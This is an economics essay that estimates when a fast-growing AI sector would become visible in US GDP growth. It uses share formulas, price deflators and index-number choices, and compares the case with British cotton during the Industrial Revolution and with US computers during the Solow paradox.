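Even a clear acceleration in GDP would not show that AI had caused it. US productivity growth, for example, has risen in recent years. But in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most of the increase came before generative AI spread, and they judge AI's effect on total productivity growth to be small so far.

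Economists had a similar argument about computers. Robert Gordon attributed about half of the 1990s acceleration to the business cycle and thought that much of the rest was confined to the information technology sector. Kevin Stiroh found that the acceleration had spread to other industries that invested in the equipment. Both explanations fit the same total GDP, so settling the dispute required figures for separate industries.

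Sector data can also reveal a fast-growing industry much earlier, because the rest of the economy doesn't dilute its growth. At the start of the base case, the AI sector grows 98 points faster than everything else. Even if the typical error in measuring its growth were 20 points, that gap would be almost five times the error. The same growth adds only 0.1 points to total GDP growth, one fifteenth of the normal variation. Real errors may well be smaller. Fixler and colleagues found that BEA's first estimates of quarterly growth in equipment, software and research investment differed from the latest estimates by an average of 4.7 points.

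An economist who knows the sector's share of GDP and its growth rate can calculate how much extra growth to attribute to it without waiting for GDP to accelerate. Those two numbers are hard to measure because official statistics have no separate category for AI.

The closest official categories are much broader than the AI sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) looks at an industry group that employs 1.8% of workers and includes data centres along with publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications. The group's output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, six percentage points more than its average annual growth since 2010. Output per worker in the whole economy rose 2.2%, about one point above average. The change is much easier to see in the sector than in the whole economy.

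The St. Louis Fed suggests only that AI may be the cause. The figures cover only one year and don't separate AI services from the rest of the group. They also measure real output, so they depend on how statisticians adjust for changing prices.

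## Which growth rate belongs in the formula: revenue or quality-adjusted output?

The formula needs both. Revenue growth determines how fast the AI sector's share of GDP rises, because that share is a ratio of dollar amounts. The growth of quality-adjusted output determines how much a given share adds to real GDP growth. The base case could use one number for both because it held relative prices fixed.

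When AI prices fall, "doubling every year" could mean that the sector's revenue doubles or that its quality-adjusted output does. Suppose the sector starts at 0.1% of GDP, prices elsewhere are stable, and the price of AI halves every year. If revenue doubles each year, output quadruples. The sector's share of GDP rises as in the base case, but each percentage point of share adds 2.98 points of extra growth instead of 0.98, so the sector adds one point to GDP growth after 1.8 years instead of 3.5. If output doubles each year instead, revenue stays flat. The sector's share then falls slightly each year as the rest of the economy grows, and it never adds more than 0.1 points to GDP growth.

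Which case is closer to reality depends on how much more AI people buy when it gets cheaper.

### From quantities to shares

Economists describe that response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is roughly the percentage by which purchases of AI rise, relative to purchases of everything else, when the relative price of AI falls by 1%. Write *q* for the quantity of AI divided by the quantity of everything else, and *p* for the price of AI divided by the price of everything else. If σ is constant,

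*q* = *k* × *p*^(−σ)

where *k* stands for how much people want AI at a given price. Solving for the price shows that *p* is proportional to *q*^(−1/σ), so sellers have to cut the price to sell more. Spending on AI relative to spending on everything else is *p* × *q*. In an economy with only these two goods, both sold to final users, that ratio is the odds of the AI sector's share. The odds are therefore proportional to *q*^(1 − 1/σ), and

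growth of the odds = (1 − 1/σ) × growth gap in quantities

where both growth rates are logarithmic. The table applies this to the base case, reading "doubling" as a doubling of quality-adjusted output. The share starts at 0.1%, the rest of the economy grows 2%, and the threshold is one point of extra growth.

| σ | Odds when relative output doubles | Years until the sector adds one point |
|---|---|---|
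| 0.5 | halve | never |
| 1 | stay the same | never |
| 2 | rise 41% | 6.9 |
| 4 | rise 68% | 4.6 |
| very large | double | 3.5 |

If σ is below 1, the price falls by a larger proportion than the quantity rises, so faster output growth makes the sector's share of GDP shrink faster. A farm sector with a bumper harvest, for example, can sell more grain for less money in total.

At σ = 1 the two effects cancel, so the share stays at 0.1% however fast output grows, and the sector adds the same 0.1 points to growth every year. At σ = 2, halving the price makes customers buy four times as much, so their spending doubles. If σ is very large, as in the base case, AI can replace other goods almost perfectly and customers will buy nearly any amount at the going price.

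Semiconductors seem to have been close to σ = 1. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, point out that quality-adjusted chip output grew enormously for decades while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable, because each generation was much cheaper per unit of performance. If a sector stays at 0.5% of GDP and its real output grows 50% a year, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth every year. Because that contribution is constant, it doesn't make GDP growth accelerate.

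The formula isolates the effect of price. A new product can also gain share because people discover uses for it, which raises *k* and makes revenue grow even at σ = 1. Anyone who can observe the sector's revenue should therefore use it directly instead of estimating σ.

### How Korinek and McKelvey measure the AI economy

Because there are no official figures for the AI sector, Korinek and McKelvey use projections of data centres' power consumption, the mix of chips installed and the power each type draws to estimate how many hours the chips ran. They then multiply the hours by rental prices to estimate US spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing capacity grew faster than spending, by more than 200% a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. A cross-check based on worldwide chip sales gives higher spending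 growth of 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island, which buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells it AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. The island includes all three parts of the AI sector: computing, model development and AI services. Little is known about how companies divide their computing, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half goes to training and research and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. Training counts at cost, as investment in models, and inference counts at 1.5 times its cost, to allow for the AI companies' margins.

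| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Less electricity and labour | 4.2 | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145% each year. Since nearly every line is a multiple of computing costs, a wrong margin would change the level more than the growth rate, unless the margin changes over time. Korinek and McKelvey can't rule out that margins are shrinking, in which case true growth was slower.

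Converting revenue to quality-adjusted output requires the price of a fixed level of ability. For inference, this price comes from tracking the cheapest model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in each tier of performance on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what models can do. The price per token, a fragment of a word, fell about 97% a year, but answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell 94%. A dollar bought about 16 times as much inference as a year earlier. For training, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance is estimated to fall by two thirds a year, which triples what a dollar of training buys.

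With these deflators, real AI GDP grew 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025, or roughly 27-fold each year. The gains from more data centres, better chips and better algorithms multiply to produce this growth. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics* (2026), a policy brief based on the same research, Korinek and McKelvey call algorithmic progress the largest of the three.

By their figures, AI output relative to the rest of the economy rose 27-fold in 2025, while the odds of the sector's share of GDP rose 2.3-fold. The formula then gives a σ of about 1.35. This treats all of the revenue growth as a response to lower prices, though some of it surely came from new customers and new uses. If the output figure is right, the true elasticity is probably lower and closer to that of semiconductors.

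### Which year's prices?

Real GDP growth is an average of each sector's real growth, weighted by its share of GDP. The AI sector's share more than doubled during 2025 while its prices fell by about 91%, so the result also depends heavily on whether the weights come from the start or the end of the year.

The three growth figures for BEA's fruit stall came from three standard indexes. The Laspeyres index uses first-year prices and gives 20%, the Paasche index uses second-year prices and gives 5.9%, and the Fisher index, their geometric mean, gives 12.7%. A fixed-weight index is a Laspeyres index that uses one base year's prices for all later years.

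BEA's main measure of real GDP used fixed weights until the 1990s. Landefeld and Parker explain why the agency gave them up in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*. The goods whose output grows fastest tend to be those whose prices rise least or fall. Valuing them at old, higher prices gives them too much weight, so fixed weights overstate growth after the base year, and the error grows over time. For years before the base year, fixed weights usually understate growth. Each time BEA moved the base year forward, its estimates of past growth therefore changed.

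Steindel's *Chain-weighting* cites the "spectacular fall in computer prices" as a particular reason for the change. BEA now calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years and chains the results by multiplying them together, so the weights are never more than a year out of date.

Price weights from a different period can also understate a sector's importance. Landefeld and Parker calculate that equipment investment accounted for 10.1% of US growth in the 1954 to 1957 expansion, using prices from the middle of that expansion. In chained dollars based on 1992, when equipment was relatively much cheaper, the figure is 6.2%.

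Over a single year, the choice between Laspeyres and Paasche hardly matters for most industries, but it matters a great deal for AI. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) puts nominal GDP at $29,298 billion in 2024 and $30,767 billion in 2025. Dividing Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP by these totals gives a share of 0.35% in 2024 and 0.81% in 2025. The next table combines those shares with their figure of 2,658% for growth in real AI output. It assumes that the rest of the economy grew 2.1%, the official figure for GDP as a whole.

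| Prices used to value AI output | Extra GDP growth in 2025 (points) |
|---|---|
| 2023 prices (fixed weights) | 101 |
| 2024 prices (Laspeyres) | 9.3 |
| 2025 prices (Paasche) | 0.8 |
| Mean of the last two (Fisher) | 5.0 |
| Fisher, linked every month | 1.9 |

The five results come from the same data. BEA's annual update in September 2026 covered both years, but revisions to GDP make little difference here. If GDP in 2024 were 1% lower, the AI sector's share would be 0.353% instead of 0.350%.

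The fixed-weight result is absurd because it puts Korinek and McKelvey's real AI GDP at $31 trillion in 2025, in 2023 dollars, which is more than all of US GDP that year. The Laspeyres figure also overstates growth, though less severely. It values 2025 AI use at 2024 prices, which were about 11 times as high, and few customers would have bought so much at those prices. The Paasche figure understates growth because it values even the most useful extra output at the new low price.

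Fisher's 5.0 points is only a rough measurement, because it lies between two numbers that differ by a factor of 11. Shorter steps narrow the gap between them. If AI output and revenue grew steadily from their 2024 levels to their 2025 levels, Fisher indexes linked month by month would give 1.9 points. Annual chaining works well when prices change by a few percent a year, but a 91% fall in a year is too large a step. A halving is still manageable. In the earlier example, where revenue doubles and prices halve, annual Fisher weights move the date of visibility only from 1.8 years to 2.2.

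Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality adjustment could add two percentage points to real US growth in 2024 and four in 2025. The annual Fisher calculation gives 2.1 and 5.0. Korinek and McKelvey call their figures an upper bound because they assume that every improvement in AI passes directly into final output. But AI sold to other businesses, such as the law firm in the earlier example, raises GDP only if it leads to more final output.

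### How fast are AI prices really falling?

The 2,658% figure depends on the deflators, and other researchers find much slower price falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) measured the price of text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways. One is a matched-model index, which follows each model's price for as long as it is on sale, and it shows prices falling about 7% a year. This index misses most of the improvement because better models arrive as new products, priced close to the models they surpass. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics nevertheless uses matched models for software in its consumer price index.

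Zhu's other method is a hedonic index, which BEA describes as a tool for finding a standard unit price for products whose quality changes rapidly, such as computers. Zhu estimated how a model's price depends on its ability, as measured by 64 benchmarks, and tracked the price of a fixed level of ability. That price fell about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. All of the decline came from better models, since the average list price rose slightly. The price fell in steps, in months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and did not fall from January to July 2026.

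Zhu's index covers a different period and only part of the AI sector, but it shows how much the deflator matters. If prices across the whole sector had fallen 40% in 2025, a 145% rise in revenue would mean that output grew about 310%, and the annual Fisher formula would give 0.8 points of extra GDP growth instead of 5.0. With the matched-model figure of 7%, it would give 0.5 points. The 40% fall would also raise the implied elasticity from 1.35 to about 2.6, because the same revenue growth would accompany a much smaller drop in price.

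The two deflators differ partly because they follow different prices. Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model in each tier, while Zhu averages over all the models on sale, including many that few people may use. Weighting by usage makes a large difference. When Zhu weighted 56 models with usage data for 2025 by the number of tokens each processed, prices fell about 95% a year. This is close to Korinek and McKelvey's 94%, though it covers only one marketplace.

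Benchmarks are a weak basis for either deflator. Early ones, such as the bar exam, soon became too easy to measure further progress (Federal Reserve, 2026). Others may have leaked into the data that companies use to train their models. Zhu found signs of this in six of the main benchmarks. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated price fall from 40% a year to 29%. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

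A lower price per token may not mean a lower price per completed task, because newer models often use more tokens on a task. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, though the data were too limited to rule it out.

### Quality and value

Even a perfect measure of ability would not show how much the ability is worth. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a reply to Korinek and McKelvey, objects that quality adjustment measures what producers supply without directly measuring what buyers value. Speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and little beyond it. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails gains almost nothing when the model also becomes able to solve olympiad problems.

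Korinek and McKelvey accept much of this. They describe their output figures as a measure of potential, and note that people often use overpowered models for simple tasks. But revenue-based measures can understate output, because many people use AI free of charge and revenue misses that use entirely. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate includes it because they start from computing. Users may also value a service at far more than they pay, but that surplus is not part of GDP under any deflator.

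Official statistics have missed falling prices before. Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's 1999 finding that the US price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones. They also cite work by David Byrne and colleagues showing that official statistics understated the fall in semiconductor prices.

Yet economists who asked whether such errors could explain the weak productivity growth after 2005 concluded that the errors were real but too small. Korinek and McKelvey agree, and they don't claim that mismeasured AI is distorting GDP much today.

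*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about much faster growth, cites evidence that BEA's revisions are largely unpredictable and predicts that agencies will measure an AI boom about as well as they measure GDP now. But early and later estimates can agree and still both understate real growth if they use a deflator that falls too slowly.

### Would prices stop falling if AI competed with human workers?

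Korinek and McKelvey think AI could depart from the semiconductor pattern. Better chips made workers more productive but still needed workers to use them, which limited how much chips could add to the economy. AI might replace the workers. Customers now compare a new model's price with the prices of older models, but if AI could do most jobs, they would compare it with wages. A firm that pays an accountant $100,000 would gain from buying an equivalent AI service at any lower price. AI prices might then fall more slowly, or even rise, while output kept growing.

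This would amount to a very large σ, and the share of GDP would grow almost as fast as quality-adjusted output. If relative output rose 27-fold again and relative prices held steady, the AI sector would go from 0.81% of GDP to about 18% in a single year. That much output, as measured by benchmarks, almost certainly could not sell at a constant price. More plausibly, prices would keep falling, but by less than before.

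Some evidence suggests that prices are falling more slowly. Korinek and McKelvey mention rising computing prices and the rapid growth of business tools such as Claude Code, and Zhu's index was flat in the first seven months of 2026. But seven months is a short period, and the margin of error on Zhu's result allows for a fall of up to 17%. A chip shortage would also produce flat prices, even if AI were not competing with wages.

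AI's share of GDP can rise while its prices fall, as long as σ is above 1, so continued price cuts would not refute the idea that AI is becoming a substitute for labour. It would count against that idea if AI revenue stopped growing faster than GDP while AI output kept growing rapidly.

The main reason for doubt is that a wage sets a ceiling on the price of AI, and competition can push the price far below it. If several companies can each run the accounting service for $5,000, none can charge $90,000 for long. Sellers could keep the price near the wage only if computing were scarce or one company had no close rivals. The ceiling may also drop, since accountants competing with cheap software may have to accept lower pay. At a price of $5,000, the service adds $5,000 to the AI sector's revenue. The other $95,000 goes to the firm as lower costs, or to its customers as lower prices.

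## What happened when cotton and computers were the fast-growing sector?

Cotton and computers each grew much faster than the rest of the economy for decades, yet neither industry's own output seems to have added a full percentage point a year to growth. British cotton output grew by only about 7% a year, so the industry would have needed a large share of the economy to add much to growth. American computer output grew by about 26% a year, but computer prices fell almost as fast as output rose, so spending on computers stayed close to 1% of total spending.

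### A modern sector that grows 3% a year

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2010) works through a case with slower growth than cotton or computers, in which a modern sector grows 3% a year and the rest of the economy grows 0.5%. The table shows how much larger the economy becomes than it would have been without the modern sector. The last two columns show the results of the share formula for the same inputs.

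| Years from the start | Economy larger by (modern sector starts at 4%) | Economy larger by (starts at 8%) | Modern sector's share (starts at 4%) | Extra growth in points (starts at 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 0.10 |
| 25 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 9.7% | 19.3% | 12.5% | 0.31 |
| 75 | 21.3% | 42.4% | 20.8% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 42.7% | 85.4% | 32.7% | 0.82 |
| 150 | 155.5% | 311.0% | 62.4% | 1.56 |

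After 50 years the economy is only 9.7% larger, and Wrigley points out that estimates of past output are too rough to detect such a difference with confidence. The sector takes 113 years to add one percentage point to annual growth, or 83 years if it starts at 8%.

Doubling the starting share therefore shortens the time by 30 years here, compared with only one year in the base case, where the sector doubles every year. A slow sector needs decades to double its size relative to the rest of the economy, so a factor-of-two error in its measured size changes the estimated time by decades. Historians of the Industrial Revolution ended up arguing about this kind of error.

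Wrigley doubts that the arithmetic explains what happened in England, because it assumes that the modern sector can grow at 3% indefinitely. Before coal, an economy got nearly all its food, fuel and raw materials from the land. Faster growth required more sheep, timber and charcoal from the same land, so costs rose and growth soon slowed. Wrigley thinks the main question is why growth did not slow again, and his answer is coal. Coal had been replacing wood in England for two centuries. For most of that time it did little to raise output per worker, but it supplied heat without using up woodland. Once steam engines could turn the heat into motion, coal also lifted the limit on mechanical power.

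### How fast cotton grew

Britain grew no cotton, so its raw cotton imports are a rough guide to how much its mills produced. *Recapping the Malthusian World*, a set of lecture slides on economic history, puts these imports at 56 million pounds by weight in 1771 to 1780 and 10 billion in 1851 to 1860. Imports therefore grew 6.7% a year, doubling every 11 years. Growth was fastest between the 1770s and the 1780s, at about 13% a year.

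The British economy grew about 1.4% a year between 1760 and 1831, by the estimates most historians now accept. With a gap of 5.3 points, cotton would have needed to be about 19% of the economy to add one point to growth. *British and European industrialization* (Harley, 2013) reports that all manufacturing employed about 42% of English men in the early nineteenth century, so cotton alone would have had to be nearly half as large as that.

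Falling prices also held down the industry's share. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and by the early nineteenth century coarse cotton yarn cost about a third of what it had in the middle of the eighteenth. The price of finer yarn fell much further. Exports offset some of this. Foreign customers bought half the output by 1815 and two thirds later, so the industry grew much larger than it could have on domestic sales. But Harley adds that competition passed the savings on to buyers, so part of the benefit went abroad.

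### The dispute over weights

In the 1980s, economic historians lowered their estimates of growth over the whole period, largely by changing the weights given to each series. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated in 1962 that between 1760 and 1831 national product quadrupled and output per head rose 99%, or 1.0% a year. In 1985, Nicholas Crafts concluded that national product rose 2.7-fold and output per head only 26%, or 0.3% a year. According to Wrigley, Crafts used the same data and method as Deane and Cole but weighted the series differently.

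Wrigley notes that historians broadly agree on how large the economy was by about 1850, so lower estimates of earlier growth imply that Britain started out richer. On Deane and Cole's figures, output per head in 1760 was half its 1831 level, and on Crafts's figures it was 79%. Much of the prosperity once credited to cotton mills and steam engines must have existed before them.

Some of the overstatement came from gaps in the data. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial production lacked figures for a group of industries together about as large as cotton. Harley pointed out in 1982 that the index implicitly gave them all cotton's growth rate, so it in effect counted cotton twice. Suppose cotton was 6% of industry and grew 7% a year while everything else grew 1%. Cotton would raise industrial growth from 1% to 1.36%, and counting it twice would raise it to 1.72%.

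Using old prices can have a similar effect. An index that applied 1750s prices to early nineteenth-century yarn would value each pound of coarse yarn at about three times its price at the time of production.

Deirdre McCloskey estimated how much each modernised industry contributed to national productivity growth by multiplying its productivity gain by its weight in the economy. She estimated agriculture separately and attributed the rest of national productivity growth to all other sectors. Temin's *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* lists her results alongside later versions by Crafts and Harley. The figures are percentage points a year from 1780 to 1860, with some industries combined.

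| Sector | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Woollens and worsteds | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Iron | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Canals, railways and shipping | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Agriculture | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Everything else | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Crafts kept all of McCloskey's industry figures and changed only total productivity growth, which McCloskey had taken from Deane and Cole. The whole reduction of 0.48 points therefore came out of "everything else". Cotton's contribution stayed at 0.18 points, but its share of the total rose from 15% to a quarter.

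### Was the rest of the economy standing still?

A remainder of 0.07 points, or 0.02 in Harley's version, is weak evidence that little changed outside a few industries, because it includes the errors in all the other figures. Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, argue that those errors are large and tend to hide growth. The weights depend on estimates of how many people worked in each occupation. Peter Lindert, who helped produce the estimates, warned that they could be wrong by as much as 60% even for broad groups such as industry and agriculture. The estimates come mainly from burial records, which seldom give the occupations of women and children, although both were a growing part of the factory workforce.

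Crafts's sample of industries also leaves out food processing, metal wares, furniture, chemicals and engineering. For services, he assumed that output before 1801 grew at the same rate as the population. Wrigley calls this assumption "deeply improbable", even though he thinks Crafts is closer to the truth than Deane and Cole.

Berg and Hudson also reject the division into a modern sector and a traditional one. The paper, wool, soap and candle industries mechanised but grew slowly, while coal mining and construction grew at a respectable pace with mostly manual methods. Growth rates were therefore a poor guide to where technology was changing. The share formula still holds, but the growth rate of the rest of the economy is not a reliable estimate of how fast the economy would have grown without the new technology.

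Temin used trade figures to test the view that technical progress was confined to cotton and iron. If it had been, Britain should have specialised in those goods and imported more of its other manufactures. Cotton did rise from 18% of manufactured exports in the mid-1790s to 53% in the mid-1830s, while woollens fell from 27% to 17%. But manufactures other than cotton, woollens and iron still made up 28% of these exports in the 1830s and 36% in the 1850s. They included linen, cutlery, earthenware, soap and hats, and Temin saw no sign that cotton was displacing them. Crafts and Harley later replied with a trade model in which a fast-growing population and limited farmland could lead to the same wide range of exports.

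Neither side argues that cotton itself contributed much more. The unresolved dispute is about all the other industries, and the answer still depends on weights that nobody recorded at the time. People at the time could easily see the mills. Berg and Hudson quote Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote in 1806 that the progress of British manufactures "exceeds all credibility". For similar reasons, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that lower estimates of national income are not enough reason to abandon the idea of an industrial revolution, which is much older than the practice of measuring one by economic growth.

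### The Solow paradox

Economists had far better data for computers than for cotton, and could follow the technology as it spread. American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s and stayed slow for two decades, even as firms bought more and more computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

Solow had also pioneered growth accounting, the method economists used to investigate the paradox. It divides output growth among inputs such as labour, buildings and computers. Each input contributes its growth rate multiplied by its share of total income, so even a very fast-growing input contributes little while its share is small. The remainder is called multifactor productivity and includes gains from better technology and organisation.

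Economists estimate computers' share of income from what a computer must earn to be worth owning, because the share cannot be observed directly. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) gives figures for personal computers in 1997. A firm needed a net return of about 4%, plus about 30% to cover depreciation and 34% to cover falling computer prices, so a dollar's worth of computers had to earn 68 cents a year. The share is that rate times the value of all the computers in use, divided by total income.

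Oliner and Sichel of the Federal Reserve had used this approach in 1994 to argue that there was no puzzle, only "unrealistic expectations". *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998) reports their earlier results. In 1993 computers were 2.0% of the capital stock and earned 0.9% of income. From 1980 to 1992 they contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth of 2.3%. Assuming that computers earned much higher returns than other equipment raised the contribution only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

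Other calculations gave similar answers. Haimowitz, in *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy*, found that the stock of business computers grew 35% a year from 1972 to 1996 and contributed 0.31 percentage points a year to output growth. The contribution rose to 0.60 points at most when he allowed for large benefits to other firms, which might learn from the buyer's experience.

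Steam power had followed a similar course. Crafts estimated that income from British steam engines was about 0.4% of national income between 1800 and 1830, according to *Recapping the Malthusian World*. Steam power per worker was growing 3.9% a year, so the engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Between 1830 and 1860, steam added 0.29 points a year, mostly through railways.

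### Other explanations for the paradox

Computers added little to output because their share was small, but that doesn't explain the sharp slowdown in multifactor productivity, which growth accounting counts separately. Triplett therefore reviewed six other explanations.

Some economists suspected that official price indexes for computers fell too fast and so exaggerated the growth of computer output. Triplett rejects this idea because the indexes made no allowance for the growing amount of software sold with each machine, which would have made them fall too slowly.

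A more promising idea was that computers were raising output in industries where it is poorly measured. More than 70% of private computer investment went into trade, finance, property and other services, and statisticians struggle even to define the output of a bank. Triplett thinks this error probably does hide some productivity growth, but too little to explain the slowdown. Poorly measured industries became more important only gradually, while productivity growth slowed abruptly after 1973. Other benefits, such as software that makes work more pleasant, may not belong in GDP at all.

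The economic historian Paul David suggested that computers needed more time to raise productivity. Electrification had no visible effect on factory productivity until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. Triplett doubts the comparison because the price of computing power had fallen more than two thousandfold in about 45 years, while electricity prices only began to fall in the fourth decade. Water and steam power therefore stayed in use long after electricity arrived, and electricity spread first to new uses. Cheap computers quickly replaced punched-card sorters and mechanical calculators, and their new uses tended to become less valuable as computing got cheaper. If Triplett is right, people had already put computers to some of their most valuable uses.

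Computers may also have been less productive than they looked. Triplett cites a newspaper report that firms abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion, and notes that workers lose time relearning software after each upgrade.

The last explanation is that people counted innovations when they should have looked at percentage growth. The average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. It added more products after 1972 than in the earlier period, but the total only doubled, after having quadrupled between 1948 and 1972. A larger economy needs more new products each year to keep growing at the same rate, so an increase in their number doesn't show that growth has sped up.

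### What changed after 1995

Productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, and Oliner and Sichel repeated their calculation. The figures cover American business outside farming. Growth rates are logarithmic, and contributions are in percentage points a year.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.43% | 1.61% | 2.66% |
| Computer hardware's share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
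| Growth of the stock of hardware | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution to output from using hardware | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Contribution to output from using all information technology | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Contribution to output from better production of computers and their chips | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Growth in output per hour rose by 1.05 percentage points between the last two periods. Oliner and Sichel attribute 0.46 points of this to greater use of information technology and 0.26 to more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them. Together these account for about two thirds of the acceleration.

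The rising income share of computers explains little of the acceleration in the late 1990s. If the stock of hardware had kept growing 17.5% a year, the increase in its income share from 1.4% to 1.8% would have raised its contribution to growth by only about 0.07 percentage points. The contribution actually rose by 0.38 points, mostly because the stock grew twice as fast. The acceleration therefore came mainly from a burst of faster investment rather than the slow build-up that the share formula describes.

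Other economists using broadly similar data disagreed about the size of the effect. Karl Whelan put the contribution from using hardware at 0.82 percentage points a year for 1996 to 1998, mainly because he assumed that old machines stay fully productive until their owners scrap them. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36, using a broader definition of output and assuming that new equipment takes a year to become productive. Michael Kiley got −0.27 for 1985 to 1998 because he assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work. Oliner and Sichel object that his method treats support and training as costs that largely disappear once an investment boom ends, although mature computer systems need them too.

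Economists agreed more about the industry that made the computers. Robert Gordon, who was sceptical about the wider benefits, multiplied the industry's share of business output by its labour productivity growth. This put its contribution at 0.23 percentage points for 1972 to 1995 (0.9% of 25.1) and 0.53 points for the late 1990s (1.5% of 35.1). The increase of 0.3 points was close to Oliner and Sichel's estimate. Gordon had at first concluded that this increase accounted for the entire rise in underlying productivity growth. After revisions to the national accounts, his estimate of that rise went from 0.3 to 0.5 points, so some of it could have come from elsewhere in the economy.

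### Testing the formula on computers

Computers also allow a direct test of the share formula. According to Haimowitz, real computer output grew just over 26% a year from 1982 to 1996, while the whole economy grew just under 2.6%. At fixed prices, the ratio of computer output to the rest of the economy's output should have risen by a factor of 1.26/1.026 each year, or about 18 over the 14 years.

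In 1982, computers were about 1% of spending. An economist who knew this, predicted the sector's growth perfectly and used the formula with fixed prices would have expected computers to add one percentage point to growth by 1989, two years after Solow's remark. The same forecast would have put computers at 15% of the economy by 1996, adding 3.6 points to growth.

Computers' share of output rose much less than forecast. Oliner and Sichel put it at 1.0% of business output in current dollars for 1974 to 1990, 1.1% for 1991 to 1995 and 1.3% for 1996 to 1999, so the odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 18. Gordon's shares, 0.9% through 1995 and 1.5% afterward, give a factor of 1.7. With a share of 1.3%, extra growth comes to 0.3 points, a twelfth of the forecast.

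Falling prices account for nearly all of the difference. In the official index that Triplett reproduces, computer prices drop from 404.9 in 1982 to 45.5 in 1996, a fall of 89%. Relative output rose eighteenfold while computer prices fell ninefold, so the odds in current dollars would have doubled if other prices had stayed constant. But other prices were rising, and if they rose 2.5% to 3% a year, the odds went up by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4. This matches the spending shares more closely than we should expect, since the sources define the computer sector differently and the earliest share is an average over 17 years. Correcting for these problems could not plausibly raise the factor from 1.3 to 18.

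The elasticity of substitution was only about 1.1 or 1.2. As computers got cheaper, customers bought far more computing power but spent only slightly more money. Even if real output had kept growing 26% a year, the sector's share of spending was rising so slowly that it would have taken between 40 and 90 years from 1982 for the sector to add one percentage point to growth.

The official figures made this easy to miss. Haimowitz calculates computers' share from real spending, which puts it at 0.29% in 1982–86 and 1.58% in 1992–96, a more than fivefold rise. Haimowitz prefers real shares because they show how far computers had spread. But they value the machines of the early 1980s at the much lower prices of the 1990s, so an industry that already accounted for about 1% of spending appears as 0.29%. Putting those shares into the formula would make computers look like a small sector quickly becoming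 visible in GDP, when in current dollars the sector was larger and its share was barely rising.

Haimowitz also projected how much computers in use would contribute to growth in 2006. The contribution would rise to almost 0.9 percentage points if their income share and stock grew as they had from 1992 to 1996. It would be 0.55 points at the average rates for the 1990s, 0.24 at the slow rates of 1987 to 1991, and 2.6 at the boom rates of 1977 to 1981. All four projections start from the same 1996 data and use growth rates that had occurred within the previous 20 years.

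## How large is AI in the US economy in 2026, and is it visible yet?

Estimates of AI's size run from about 0.3% to 1.4% of US GDP. That range includes 1.02%, the share at which a sector that doubles every year adds a percentage point to growth. But the estimates count different things, which grow at very different rates, so the share formula puts that first extra point anywhere from 2025 to 2030. AI spending has been easy to see in the investment figures since early 2025, but imports have offset much of its effect on GDP growth, so the GDP data are still inconclusive.

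### What AI developers earn

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest specialist AI developers, had combined revenue of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. The paper also cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for all generative AI worldwide. These figures are rough, as Axios had already reported about $120 billion for the two companies in July.

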